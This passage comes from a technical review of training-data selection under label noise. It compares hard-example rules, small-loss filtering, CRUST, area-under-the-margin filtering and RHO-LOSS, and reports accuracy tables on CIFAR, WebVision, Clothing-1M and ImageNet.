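| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 61% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, 10% of labels switched | 28% | 23% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 42% | 42% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% of labels switched | 4% | 4% | 50% |
| CINIC-10 | 36% | 50% | 80% |
| CINIC-10, 10% of labels switched | 16% | 16% | 78% |
| Clothing-1M | 65% | 64% | 70% |

On clean CIFAR-10, selecting the images with the highest loss gave a final accuracy 3 points higher than uniform selection. With 10% wrong labels, its accuracy was 57 points lower than uniform selection's, although the wrong labels lowered the accuracy of uniform selection by only 2 points. Mindermann and colleagues tracked which images each rule chose and found that both rules that favour hard examples chose far more mislabelled images than uniform selection did.

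However, the rules also lost on clean CIFAR-100 and clean CINIC-10, by 12 to 44 points. Keeping a tenth of every batch is aggressive, and the win on CIFAR-10 may be the exception. Comparing each clean row with the noisy row beneath it isolates the effect of wrong labels. Selecting by loss did 62, 38 and 20 points worse with switched labels, while uniform selection never did more than 4 points worse.

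Clothing-1M is the only collection in the table with real web errors, and its gap is just 5 points despite a noise rate of about 38%. This is probably partly because the networks had already trained on ImageNet. The errors are also milder. The network gives the wrong label a fair probability when two garments look alike, so the loss is lower than it would be for a random label. The hard-first rules were still much slower. Selecting by loss took eight epochs to reach 60% accuracy and selecting by gradient norm took thirteen, while uniform selection took two.

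Keeping the hardest examples can stop helping even when no label is wrong. On handwritten digits, both rules sped up training when the data were clean. They did worse when Mindermann and colleagues switched 10% of the labels at random, when they switched half the labels in the most easily confused classes, and when they trained on generated digits that could reasonably be read more than one way. Such ambiguous digits may have no correct answer for the network to learn, so their loss stays high. In a further experiment, they kept all the images from 20 classes of CIFAR-100 and only 6% of those from the other 80. Both rules chose images from the rare classes more often than uniform selection did. Those images were hard because the network had seen few like them, but they would also be rare in use, so learning them did little for overall accuracy.

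One variant of gradient-norm selection draws images with a large gradient norm more often, then scales down their gradients so that the average update matches that of uniform selection. Its final accuracy was 89% on clean CIFAR-10, 84% with switched labels and 70% on Clothing-1M, within 2 points of uniform selection each time. The scaling keeps wrong labels from having more influence than they would under uniform selection, but it also removes most of the benefit of favoring hard examples. Mindermann and colleagues instead propose the reducible holdout loss, which corrects each image's loss using a second network trained on separate data.

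### What hard-first rules select when people made the mistakes

Randomly switched labels are close to the worst case for rules that keep the hardest examples, because many of them are on easy pictures, which people are less likely to mislabel. Park and colleagues tested the rules on human labeling errors in CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. They chose each subset once, after 10 epochs of training (30 for CIFAR-100N), and then trained new networks on it.

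In the version of CIFAR-10N with about 18% wrong labels, 67.5% of the fifth of images that GraNd scored as hardest were mislabelled. That is 6,750 of 10,000 images, and about three quarters of the roughly 9,000 mislabelled images in the whole collection. A random fifth would have contained about 1,800. In the version with 40% wrong labels, the hardest fifth was 91.5% mislabelled, and on CIFAR-100N it was 93.9%.

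Park and colleagues trained on the subsets with re-labelling methods, which correct suspect labels during training. The accuracies below are for one of these methods, DivideMix, on the 18% version.

| Rule | Wrong labels at 20% kept | Accuracy at 20% kept | 40% kept | 60% kept | 80% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraNd | 67.5% | 21.8% | 60.9% | 92.5% | 94.8% |
| Margin | 29.7% | 68.5% | 88.5% | 93.2% | 94.7% |
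| Forgetting | 17.0% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 94.5% | 95.1% |
| Uniform selection | about 18% | 87.5% | 91.9% | 93.7% | 94.8% |

With SOP+, another re-labelling method, and 20% of the data kept, accuracy was 24.2% for GraNd, 52.1% for margin, 82.4% for forgetting and 87.5% for uniform selection. GraNd did poorly even with labels corrected during training, presumably because a method that infers the right label from similar pictures has few correct labels to use when two thirds of the labels are wrong.

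Some of GraNd's collapse at 20% kept would have happened on clean labels too, so the effect of the noise is easier to see at 40% kept. In Zheng and colleagues' results on clean CIFAR-10, EL2N, a close relative of GraNd, is 3 points below uniform selection at 30% kept and 1 point above it at 50%. On CIFAR-10N, GraNd is 31 points below uniform selection at 40% kept. The two studies trained their networks differently, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The harm disappears only at 80% kept, where 21.5% of GraNd's subset is mislabelled, barely more than in the whole collection.

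The margin rule ignores labels, yet nearly 30% of the pictures it selected were mislabeled, compared with 18% of the whole collection. This is probably because people mislabel ambiguous pictures more often, and the network is also uncertain about them. Ignoring labels therefore protects a selection rule only against errors on easy pictures.

The forgetting rule did not select any extra wrong labels on CIFAR-10N, which seems to contradict Toneva and colleagues. They changed 20% of CIFAR-10's labels at random and found that the mislabelled images were forgotten most often, and that every one of them was forgotten at least once. But they counted over 200 epochs and reported that the ranking only begins to resemble the final one after about 25. In ten epochs, an image can be forgotten at most five times, and the network cannot forget a label it has not yet fitted. The kind of label error also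 differed.

Forgetting also shows that preferring hard images can still help when labels are noisy, if it does not bring in extra wrong labels. On CIFAR-100N with 80% of the images kept, DivideMix reached 66.6% accuracy when trained on the forgetting subset and 58.6% on the uniform one. With SOP+ the gap was smaller, at 65.8% against 64.4%.

The same rule failed on ImageNet-1K with 20% injected errors, where Park and colleagues trained with SOP+.

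| Share kept | Forgetting | Uniform selection |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.1% | 27.8% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 42.5% |
| 20% | 50.6% | 52.7% |
| 40% | 57.2% | 59.2% |

Wrong labels are probably the main cause of the failure when 5% or 10% of the images are kept. On ImageNet-1K with its official labels, Zheng and colleagues kept 10% and got 52.3% accuracy both with selection by forgetting count and with uniform selection. They counted forgetting over 90 epochs and trained a different network, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the pattern that injected errors affect forgetting counts strongly and human errors much less. The jump from 8.3% to 50.6% when the share kept doubles from 10% to 20% is harder to explain. It suggests that the harmful images are concentrated in the most forgotten tenth, and that the next tenth contains enough usable images to make up for them.

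### Dropping only the very hardest images

If mislabelled images are concentrated at the top of the difficulty ranking, an obvious fix is to discard the hardest images and keep the next hardest. An early experiment by Toneva and colleagues suggested that this could work. They removed blocks of 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, from the least forgotten to the most. Removing more-forgotten blocks reduced accuracy more, but the loss shrank for the most forgotten images, so some of these seem to hurt training even with the official labels.

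Paul and colleagues tested whether leaving out the hardest images helps. They ranked the CIFAR-10 images by EL2N score after ten epochs, trained on a block of 40% of them, and repeated this with progressively harder blocks. Accuracy improved until the block included the very hardest images. With the official labels, the best block left out about 500 of the hardest images, or 1% of the collection. With 10% of the labels randomised, the best block left out more. When they kept 50% of the images and used the official labels, leaving out the hardest no longer helped.

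The best cut-off thus depends on the noise rate, the share of images kept, and the collection. Zheng and colleagues combined a cut-off with a method that spreads the selection over the remaining easy and hard images, and searched for the best cut-off in steps of 10 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, it was 0% when they kept at least 50% of the images, 10% when they kept 20% or 30%, and 30% when they kept 10%. On CIFAR-100, it rose from 10% to 50% as the share kept fell from 70% to 10%. Both collections have few wrong labels, so the cut-off there mainly makes room for ordinary images.

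Park and colleagues' counts show how much the right cut-off moves with the noise rate. They give the share of wrong labels in GraNd's hardest 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of CIFAR-10N, and subtracting each count from the next gives the share in each successive fifth. (The easiest fifth is missing here because the noise rates of the full collection are too heavily rounded.)

| Part of the ranking | Wrong labels, 18% version | Wrong labels, 40% version |
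|---|---|---|
| Hardest fifth | 67.5% | 91.5% |
| Second fifth | 15.9% | 67.3% |
| Third fifth | 2.4% | 33.8% |
| Fourth fifth | 0.2% | 7.8% |

In the version with 18% wrong labels, discarding the hardest fifth of the images works tolerably well. The next-hardest fifth has a slightly lower share of wrong labels than a random sample, and its images are still harder than average. In the version with 40% wrong labels, two thirds of the labels in that second fifth are wrong. Reaching a part of the ranking with fewer than 10% wrong labels would require discarding the hardest 60% of the collection, including about 10,700 correctly labelled images.

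Anyone using a cut-off therefore needs to know roughly how many labels are wrong and how well the score separates them from hard images. One way to estimate both is to check the labels of 200 randomly chosen images from each fifth of the ranking. The margin of error for each fifth is then at most about 7 percentage points, which is enough to see where the share of wrong labels drops. This takes 1,000 checks and no extra training runs, but it does not show which cut-off gives the most accurate network.

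Paul and colleagues keep images whose scores fall within a window, and they choose both ends of the window by comparing settings on a validation set, a separate set of labelled images. They advise caution about excluding high-scoring images without a validation set. For a web collection, people would have to check the validation labels, because otherwise a network could score well by reproducing the search engine's mistakes. Each setting also requires a training run, although Paul and colleagues suggest that a different network can do the tuning, which would save computing if that network is smaller.

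Every cut-off removes some correctly labelled images. In the 18% version of CIFAR-10N, removing the hardest fifth discards about 3,250 correctly labelled images along with 6,750 mislabelled ones, because the two groups have similarly high scores. A cut-off can also leave outliers in. In the ten-class example, the outlier ranks below the mislabelled easy picture and above the hard, correctly labelled one, so a cut-off that removes only the mislabelled picture leaves the outlier at the top. The experiments with cut-offs used collections without outliers, so they provide little evidence about WebVision.

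## Keeping only examples that look correctly labelled

Rules that keep the hardest examples also keep mislabelled ones, because wrong labels produce high losses. Small-loss selection instead keeps the examples with the lowest loss, which are probably labelled correctly. It filters out random label errors well, but it can miss the errors that search queries cause. When used to choose a small training set, it often performs worse than uniform selection.

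### Warm-up, ranking and cut-off

The procedure starts with a warm-up, a few epochs of ordinary training on the whole collection. After too few epochs the network hasn't learned the correct labels, and after too many it has memorised wrong ones. Either mistake spoils the selection, according to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025). *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process* (2025) reports that, on CIFAR-10 with injected errors, the share of mislabelled images for which the network predicted the given wrong label fell at first, then rose to 100%. The best time to score the images is probably near the low point, but finding it requires trusted labels.

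Early stopping matters for scoring examples even when it doesn't improve the final network, because once a network has memorised the wrong labels, its losses no longer separate them from the right ones. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that large image networks with competitive accuracy gain nothing from early stopping, even with many wrong labels.

After the warm-up, the rule ranks the images by loss and keeps those with the lowest loss. If the aim is only to filter errors, the natural choice is to discard a share equal to the noise rate. With 34% wrong labels, a batch of 128 images contains about 84 correctly labelled ones, so the rule keeps 84. If the noise rate is underestimated at 20%, the rule keeps 102 images, of which at least 18 are mislabelled, and if it is overestimated at 50%, the rule keeps 64 and discards at least 20 correctly labelled images.

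Sun and colleagues object to rules that drop a fixed share of every batch, because even a share that matches the average proportion of wrong labels will be wrong for most batches. By chance alone, a random batch of 128 will usually contain between 33 and 54 wrong labels.

### From fixed drop rates to adaptive thresholds

Two methods from 2018 made the idea popular. In MentorNet, a teacher network learns how much weight each example should get, and the classifier trains with those weights. Co-teaching trains two classifiers, each on the small-loss images that the other selects from a batch. They exchange images because a network trained on its own selections tends to reinforce its own mistakes, and two networks with different starting parameters make partly different ones.

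Co-teaching worked very well on CIFAR-10 when 40% of the labels were changed at random. *Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (Pleiss, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports 86.5% accuracy for Co-teaching, compared with 56.7% for ordinary training and 90.3% for training on the correctly labelled images alone. With 80% of the labels wrong, Co-teaching reached only 19.3%, barely better than ordinary training.

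Co-teaching needs the noise rate as an input. A follow-up, INCV, estimates the rate by cross-validation before running Co-teaching. DivideMix, from 2020, fits two bell curves to the losses of the whole collection before every epoch and treats an image as correctly labelled if it more likely belongs to the low-loss curve. It therefore doesn't need a fixed noise rate, but it has to compute the loss of every image before each epoch.

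Sun and colleagues avoid that pass by scoring the images in each batch during training. The score measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the label, and an image counts as clean if its own score or that of its nearest neighbours meets a threshold. The threshold differs between classes and adjusts automatically during training, which should suit WebVision because its classes differ too much in noise rate for a single cut-off. The method also compares the predictions for two altered copies of each image and treats the image as an outlier if the predictions differ strongly.

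### When a nearly pure subset loses to a random one

Better filtering is not enough, because the cleanest subset is not always the best one. Park and colleagues compared small-loss selection with uniform selection on datasets with human labelling errors. The accuracies below are for the re-labelling method SOP+.

| Collection | Share kept | Wrong labels, small-loss | Accuracy, small-loss | Accuracy, uniform |
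|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, 18% wrong | 20% | 0.1% | 77.6% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, 18% wrong | 80% | 4.0% | 94.3% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 20% | 0.8% | 78.8% | 81.9% |
| CIFAR-10N, 40% wrong | 80% | 26.2% | 92.3% | 91.8% |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 20% | 3.5% | 48.5% | 46.5% |
| CIFAR-100N, 40% wrong | 80% | 27.4% | 66.1% | 64.4% |

In the first row, small-loss selection finished 10 points behind a random subset, even though its 10,000 images included only about 10 wrong labels, compared with about 1,800 in the random subset. The 10,000 images with the lowest loss are the easiest of roughly 41,000 correctly labelled ones, and easy images are largely redundant. On clean CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues found that the easiest fifth of the images did 7 points worse than a random fifth, so most of the gap would probably exist without any label noise. The wrong labels in the random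 subset also did less damage than usual, because SOP+ could correct many of them by comparing the images with similar, correctly labelled ones.

On CIFAR-100N, that repair is harder. A random fifth contains about 100 images per class, of which only about 60 have correct labels, and small-loss selection raises the number of correct ones to about 96. It seems to win when the noise rate is high and correct images are scarce. A high noise rate alone doesn't seem to be enough, since small-loss selection still lost on the 40% version of CIFAR-10N, where a random fifth has about 600 correct images per class. On ImageNet-1K with 20% injected errors, it lost at every size tested, scoring 42.7% against 52.7% with a fifth of the images kept.

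The lead on CIFAR-100N also depends on the training method. With DivideMix instead of SOP+, small-loss selection was ahead by 33.3% to 30.5% when keeping a fifth of the examples, a difference within the spread between runs, and behind by 47.4% to 55.3% when keeping two fifths.

Small-loss selection works better when nearly all the images it drops are mislabelled. In the version of CIFAR-10N with 40% wrong labels, about 95% of the highest-loss fifth of the images were mislabelled, and training without them gave slightly higher accuracy than training on a random 80% of the images. In the version with 18% wrong labels, the highest-loss fifth still contained roughly 2,600 correctly labelled images, and dropping it lowered accuracy by half a point.

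Theory gives a rough idea of what purity is worth. Shubham, Karjol and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data Symmetries to Select an Optimal Subset of Training Data*, use a bound on the extra error of a two-class classifier that trains on noisy labels. For *n* examples, equally common classes and a noise rate *r* in each, the bound is proportional to

1 / ((1 − 2*r*)√*n*).

An error-free subset therefore has a better bound than the whole collection if it contains more than (1 − 2*r*)² of the examples. This threshold is 41% at a noise rate of 18% and 4% at a noise rate of 40%. The formula also implies that an error-free subset always beats a noisy one of equal size, but the first row of the table contradicts this. The formula accounts for how many labels are correct but not for which correctly labelled images remain.

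Shubham and colleagues also found that a correctly labelled subset can be less useful for training than the noisy collection it came from. They used a collection of block shapes that can be rotated and shifted in space, and kept the examples whose labels agreed with those of their nearest neighbours. When 40% of the labels were wrong, this method selected 40% of the data, all correctly labelled. A network trained on this subset reached 75.7% accuracy, compared with 54.5% for a random subset of the same size and 88.2% for the entire noisy collection.

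### Choosing central examples by their gradients

Using both the size and the direction of each image's gradient is one way to select correctly labelled images without taking only the easiest ones. *Coresets for Robust Training of Neural Networks against Noisy Labels* (Mirzasoleiman, Cao and Leskovec, 2020) introduces a version of this called CRUST.

The distances between gradients can be approximated by the distances between vectors of class probabilities minus the label. Suppose a network gives one tree frog the probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 for "tree frog", "bullfrog" and "tailed frog", and gives another 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If both labels are correct, the two vectors are 0.14 apart. If the second picture is labelled "bullfrog" instead, the distance grows to about 1.6. Two mislabelled pictures with different wrong labels are also far apart. Correctly labelled pictures of a class therefore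 cluster tightly, while randomly mislabelled ones scatter.

CRUST groups the images by the class the network currently predicts. In each group it looks for medoids, which are actual images chosen so that the others are close to at least one of them. Formally, it picks the set *S* of a fixed size that minimises

Σᵢ min_{j∈S} *d*ᵢⱼ,

where *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between the gradients of images *i* and *j*. A medoid in a crowd is close to many images, and an isolated picture only to itself. The method finds an approximate solution by adding one image at a time, and gives each medoid a weight equal to the size of its cluster. It then blends each medoid with a random member of the same cluster, mixing both pictures and labels (a technique called mixup), and trains on the blends. It chooses new medoids as the network changes.

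The argument is strongest for small subsets. Once every cluster has its medoids, adding an isolated image reduces the total distance more than adding another from the cluster, so larger subsets should contain more wrong labels. On CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong, purity did fall as the share kept rose from 30% to 70%. Accuracy was highest when 50% was kept. The 30% subset was cleaner but too small, and at least 29% of the labels in the 70% subset had to be wrong.

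Mirzasoleiman and colleagues also proved that a network trained on the medoids classifies all of them correctly if the share of wrong labels among them is small. Their proof represents each class by a number between −1 and 1 and requires that share to be below an eighth of the gap between neighbouring classes. With 50 classes, the gap is at most 2/49, so the guarantee covers noise rates of up to about 0.5%. Web collections are likely to have far higher noise rates, so the case for CRUST depends on its experiments.

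The main comparison used mini-WebVision, which has 66,000 images. CRUST kept half of them at a time, and the other methods were designed to tolerate wrong labels in various ways.

| Method | How it handles wrong labels | WebVision validation | ImageNet validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F-correction | adjusts the loss for estimated confusions between classes | 61.12% | 57.36% |
| Decoupling | trains two networks where they disagree | 62.54% | 58.26% |
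| D2L | corrects labels during training | 62.68% | 57.80% |
| MentorNet | weights examples with a teacher network | 63.00% | 57.80% |
| Co-teaching | two networks exchange small-loss images | 63.58% | 61.48% |
| INCV | cross-validation, then Co-teaching | 65.24% | 61.60% |
| CRUST | medoids, half the images at a time | 72.40% | 67.36% |

CRUST's lead of 7 points over the next best method is large, but the comparison lacks the two baselines that matter most here, uniform selection of half the images and ordinary training on all of them. Ordinary training may be a strong baseline, since it reached 67.32% on the same validation set, more than any of CRUST's rivals, in a later study with a different network, *Enhancing Sample Selection Against Label Noise by Cutting Mislabeled Easy Examples* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2025). Mixup may also account for some of the gain, although on CIFAR-10 mixup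 and the grouping by predicted class together added only about 1 point. CRUST also keeps choosing new medoids, so the network can train on many more than half of the images over the whole run.

### Area under the margin

Pleiss and colleagues look for wrong labels by tracking each example's margin throughout training. The margin is the network's raw score for the given label, before conversion to a probability, minus its highest raw score for any other class. Averaging the margin over the epochs gives the area under the margin, or AUM. A tree frog labelled "bullfrog" gets a negative AUM, because training on correctly labelled tree frogs raises the network's "tree frog" score for it.

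The cut-off can be set without estimating how many labels are wrong. Before training, the method moves a small random sample of images into a made-up extra class, so every label in that class is wrong. It then removes images whose AUM is no higher than the 99th percentile of the extra class. A second run with a different sample covers the images that were moved in the first. Both runs stop before the network starts to memorise, so together they take about as much computation as one ordinary training run.

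On the first 50 classes of WebVision, a subset of about 100,000 images, AUM removed 17.8% of the images and raised accuracy from 78.6% with ordinary training to 80.2%. INCV removed 26.2% and reached 77.9%, slightly below ordinary training. On the full Clothing-1M, AUM removed 10.7% of the images and raised accuracy from 66.5% to 70.4%. About 38% of that collection's labels are wrong, so most of the mislabelled images must have stayed in the training set.

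### Errors that a query repeats

Some of those errors probably pass because they follow a pattern. If WebVision's builders had kept "loggerhead" as a query for the turtle, the class would contain many similar photographs of the bird of the same name, all labelled "loggerhead turtle". With no class for the bird, nothing would contradict that label, and the network would learn to put both animals in the class. The birds would soon have a low loss, a high margin and gradients that agree with each other, so all the methods above would tend to keep them.

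The AUM rule can miss wrong labels that follow a regular pattern. Suppose 40% of bird pictures in a ten-class collection have wrong labels. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, a network that has learned these frequencies gives a bird picture a probability of 60% for "bird" and about 4.4% for each other class. The margin is the logarithm of the ratio of the given label's probability to that of the most likely other class, so a mislabelled bird has a margin of ln(0.044/0.6), or −2.6. If every wrong label is "dog", the margin is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.4. A bird in the fake class, which makes up an eleventh of the data, has a margin of about −1.8. A cut-off near that value catches the scattered errors but misses the regular ones.

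Pleiss and colleagues tested both cases on the CIFAR sets, creating the regular errors by changing each affected label to the next class on the list. The table gives accuracy with 40% wrong labels.

| Collection and errors | Ordinary training | After AUM filtering | Correct labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random | 56.7% | 87.5% | 90.3% |
| CIFAR-10, next class | 56.3% | 58.7% | 89.2% |
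| CIFAR-100, random | 37.5% | 61.3% | 61.0% |
| CIFAR-100, next class | 38.2% | 40.2% | 61.2% |

The filter recovers nearly everything a perfect filter would when the errors are random, but almost nothing when they are regular, although it still worked well on CIFAR-10 with 20% regular errors. CRUST did better with regular errors, reaching 88.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a noise rate of 40%. On CIFAR-100, however, its accuracy was lower with 40% regular errors (53.0%) than with 50% random errors (56.4%).

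In these tests the errors fall on random pictures of a class, so the network also sees similar pictures with the right label. An ambiguous search query instead mislabels a whole kind of picture. Bai, Han and colleagues (2023) imitated this in *Subclass-Dominant Label Noise* by labelling every landed aeroplane in CIFAR-10 as a car. Only 2.7% of the labels were wrong, but the network learned them at the start of training, so stopping training early could not reveal them.

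They then merged CIFAR-100's classes into 20 broad ones and relabelled one kind of picture in each, for example whales as fish. With 20% wrong labels, the network's best accuracy was 68.5%, against 72.3% with random errors and 85.2% with none. DivideMix, which selects images with small losses, reached 70.3%. In 17 of the 20 classes, the images it selected as correctly labelled included many mislabelled ones. Pretraining the network on the pictures without labels did not help, because it then memorised the wrong labels even faster.

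Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in Clothing-1M, including groups of sleep T-shirts labelled as underwear and leather jackets labelled as trench coats. They did not test search terms with two meanings, which may have some different effects. If the second meaning is also a class, as with the two cranes, the error teaches the network to confuse two classes it will be tested on. If it isn't, the unwanted pictures probably do less harm to measured accuracy, but they still use up part of the budget.

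### Removing wrong labels that a network learns early

Yuan and colleagues measured how much such early-learned errors reduce accuracy. They gave 20,000 of CIFAR-10's images wrong labels that depended on the picture, and sorted them into groups of 4,000 by how soon a network learned the wrong label. They then trained new networks on the 30,000 correctly labelled images plus one group at a time. The earliest-learned group reduced accuracy most, although every training set had the same noise rate of about 12%. In a related set, more than half of the early-learned errors were closer to the centre of the wrong class than to the centre of their true class in the network's embeddings, compared with 5% of the other errors. One early-learned error was an aeroplane over open sea labelled "ship".

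Their method, Early Cutting, begins with the images that the network learns soonest, where "learned" means that it predicts the given label in two consecutive epochs. This timing rule comes from *Late Stopping* (2023). A later state of the same network, from the point where it begins to overfit, then checks the selection. The method drops an image if three things hold:

- its loss is among the highest 10%;
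- the network's confidence in its own prediction is among the highest 20%;
- small changes to the picture barely affect the loss (the lowest 20%).

After a few rounds of this, a new network trains on what remains.

On mini-WebVision, Early Cutting reached 73.81%, compared with 67.32% for ordinary training and 71.56% for *Late Stopping*. On CIFAR-10 with 40% injected errors, the check added 0.3 to 1.2 points over selection by learning time alone. These comparisons also lack a uniform baseline at equal size. The check depends on the later network disagreeing with the label. It can catch the aeroplane over the sea because the collection contains plenty of correctly labelled aeroplanes, but it is much less likely to catch errors in a kind of picture that nearly always has the same wrong label.

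For those errors, Bai and colleagues train the network for longer, group the embeddings within each class, and trust only the largest group. They give each remaining group the label of the class whose images lie closest. This reached 75.5% accuracy on Clothing-1M, against 69.2% for ordinary training and 74.8% for DivideMix. The method assumes that the largest group is correctly labelled, which may be false for a class like WebVision's "lighter", where most labels are wrong. A person could instead look at a few images from each group and decide which groups to keep. With a dozen groups per class, this would take far fewer checks than inspecting every image.

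## Telling hard examples from mislabelled ones

No cut-off on one network's loss cleanly separates hard images from mislabelled ones. According to *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking*, a strict cut-off misses many hard, correctly labelled images, and a loose one lets in mislabelled ones. Separating the two groups requires more evidence about each label, which can come from another model or from tracking the network's own predictions over several epochs.

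### The reducible holdout loss

Mindermann and colleagues train a separate small network on a holdout set and record its loss on every training image. This is the image's irreducible loss, the part that remains after a model has learned from other images but not from this one. During the main training, they select from large batches, as in their tests of hard-first rules, but score each image by its reducible holdout loss, which is its loss under the current network minus its irreducible loss. Their method, RHO-LOSS, trains on the images with the highest scores.

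The earlier ten-class example comparing difficulty scores shows the effect. Suppose the trained holdout network assigns the true class a probability of 0.99 for the easy picture and 0.5 for the hard one, and its prediction for the outlier is as uncertain as the current network's.

| Picture | Loss, current network | Loss, holdout network | Reducible holdout loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, correct label | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
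| Easy, correct label | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Outlier | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |
| Easy, wrong label | 4.50 | 6.80 | −2.30 |

After the subtraction, the hard picture comes first and the mislabelled one last, because the wrong label has a high loss under both networks.

The ranking depends on how confident the holdout network is. If it gives the easy picture's correct class a probability of only 0.8, its loss on the wrong label falls to 3.81. The mislabelled picture then scores 0.69 and ranks above the hard one. A holdout network that is much less sure than the main network could therefore cause mislabelled pictures to be selected. This was not a serious problem in the tests by Mindermann and colleagues, where RHO-LOSS still gave switched labels a low priority when the holdout network was a simple one with 21 times fewer parameters than the main network.

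### Why subtracting the holdout loss works

The subtraction follows from a simple aim, which is to pick the image that would lower the loss on the holdout set the most if the network trained on it. Trying out every candidate would take far too long. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of A given B to the probability of B given A, gives the answer without the trial. Let *D* be the data the network has trained on so far, *H* the labels of the holdout set, and *y* the label of a candidate image *x*. Then

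p(*H* | *D*, *x*, *y*) = p(*H* | *D*) × p(*y* | *x*, *D*, *H*) / p(*y* | *x*, *D*).

This assumes that the picture *x* without its label says nothing about the holdout labels. The factor p(*H* | *D*) is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking. Since the loss *L* is minus the logarithm of a probability, taking logarithms leaves

score(*x*, *y*) = *L*(*y* | *x*, *D*) − *L*(*y* | *x*, *D*, *H*).

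Training on a candidate improves predictions on the holdout set exactly as much as training on the holdout set improves the prediction of the candidate's label. Seeing more tree frogs makes the label of a hard tree frog image easier to predict, so training on that image should improve predictions for other frogs. But seeing more frogs will not make "bullfrog" a more likely label for a tree frog, so training on that wrong label will not improve predictions on the holdout set.

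Computing this score exactly is infeasible for a neural network, so RHO-LOSS approximates it in three ways. It uses one ordinary network instead of averaging over all the parameter settings that fit the data. It trains the holdout network once, on the holdout set only, instead of continuing to train it on the selected images. Finally, the holdout network can be smaller than the main one.

Mindermann and colleagues measured how each approximation changes the ranking, using handwritten digits with 10% of the labels switched and some images duplicated. They compared each result with the ranking from five networks trained to convergence after every step. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

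| Version of the score | Rank correlation with the reference |
|---|---|
| One network instead of five | 0.75 |
| Also only one training step per batch | 0.76 |
| Also a fixed holdout network | 0.63 |
| Also a holdout network with a quarter of the parameters | 0.51 |

A correlation of 0.51 is moderate, though some of the drop arises because each version trains on different images, which makes the networks diverge. On CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels switched, final accuracy was higher with a fixed holdout network (88.6%) than with one that kept learning (86.1%). A holdout network that keeps learning trains on a skewed set of images, chosen to suit the main network, and its own accuracy declines. Its loss on a mislabelled image also falls along with the main network's, so the image's score stays high and RHO-LOSS selects it again.

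### Results on Clothing-1M and smaller collections

On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS brought the main network, a ResNet-50, to 72% accuracy, against 70% for uniform selection. It matched uniform selection's best accuracy over 50 epochs in only 2. It did so even though the holdout network, a ResNet-18 trained from random parameters on about 10% of the collection, reached only 62.2% accuracy.

Both parts of the score are necessary. Selecting the images with the lowest holdout loss skips wrong labels and outliers, but it does not skip images that the main network has already learned. On Clothing-1M, this rule did far worse than even selecting the images with the highest training loss. The table gives final accuracies for the image collections, with 10% of the labels switched in the noisy versions.

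| Collection | RHO-LOSS | Lowest holdout loss only | Uniform selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing-1M | 72% | 48% | 70% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91% | 60% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, labels switched | 91% | 62% | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61% | 43% | 54% |
| CIFAR-100, labels switched | 60% | 43% | 50% |
| CINIC-10 | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| CINIC-10, labels switched | 82% | 64% | 78% |

Switching labels lowered RHO-LOSS's performance by at most 1 point. The method also continued to perform well on handwritten digits when Mindermann and colleagues switched half the labels in the four most easily confused classes.

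On the CIFAR sets, however, RHO-LOSS had an advantage unrelated to selection, because its holdout set was half of the training images, which uniform selection never saw. Mindermann and colleagues also ran a version without extra data, on clean labels. They split the training set in two, trained a holdout network on each half, and scored every image with the network that had not trained on it, much as confident learning does. RHO-LOSS then reached 92.2% on CIFAR-10 against 90.8% for uniform selection, 82.1% against 80.1% on CINIC-10, and 68.1% against 67.8% on CIFAR-100. Its lead on CIFAR-100 had shrunk from 7 points to 0.3, although it was still faster.

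The Clothing-1M comparison doesn't have this flaw, because uniform selection could use the whole collection there too, so the 2-point gain is the more trustworthy result. The gain is modest, though, since DivideMix reached 74.8% on the same collection in tests by Bai and colleagues. *Unsupervised Active Learning via Natural Feature Progressive Framework* (2025) lists later uses of the idea, including scheduling training data as it arrives and picking small labelled subsets for networks that learn one task after another.

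### The cost of scoring

To train on 32 images, RHO-LOSS first computes the loss of 320. Computing a loss takes about a third of the work of a full training step on the same image, so the scoring takes 320/(3 × 32), or 3.3 times as much computation as the training. The whole step takes about 4.3 times as much computation as a step on 32 random images, so selection saves computation only if it reduces the number of steps by more than that factor. On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS matched uniform selection's best accuracy with 2.7 times fewer calculations, even counting the training of the holdout network. On clean CIFAR-100 without extra data, it reached 65% accuracy in 87 epochs and uniform selection took 142, a 1.6-fold reduction that is too small to make up for the scoring.

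Mindermann and colleagues reply that other machines can do the scoring in parallel and that one holdout model can serve many training runs, so they report epochs rather than hours. In *No Train No Gain*, Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) instead gave each method the same amount of time. They trained a version of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words, on web text for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one graphics card, then tested it on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language-understanding tasks. Scoring the candidates counted against the time limit, but preparing the holdout model did not.

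| Training time | GLUE, ordinary training | GLUE, RHO-LOSS | SuperGLUE, ordinary training | SuperGLUE, RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.7 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| 12 hours | 77.8 | 76.5 | 58.5 | 57.8 |
| 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 58.7 |

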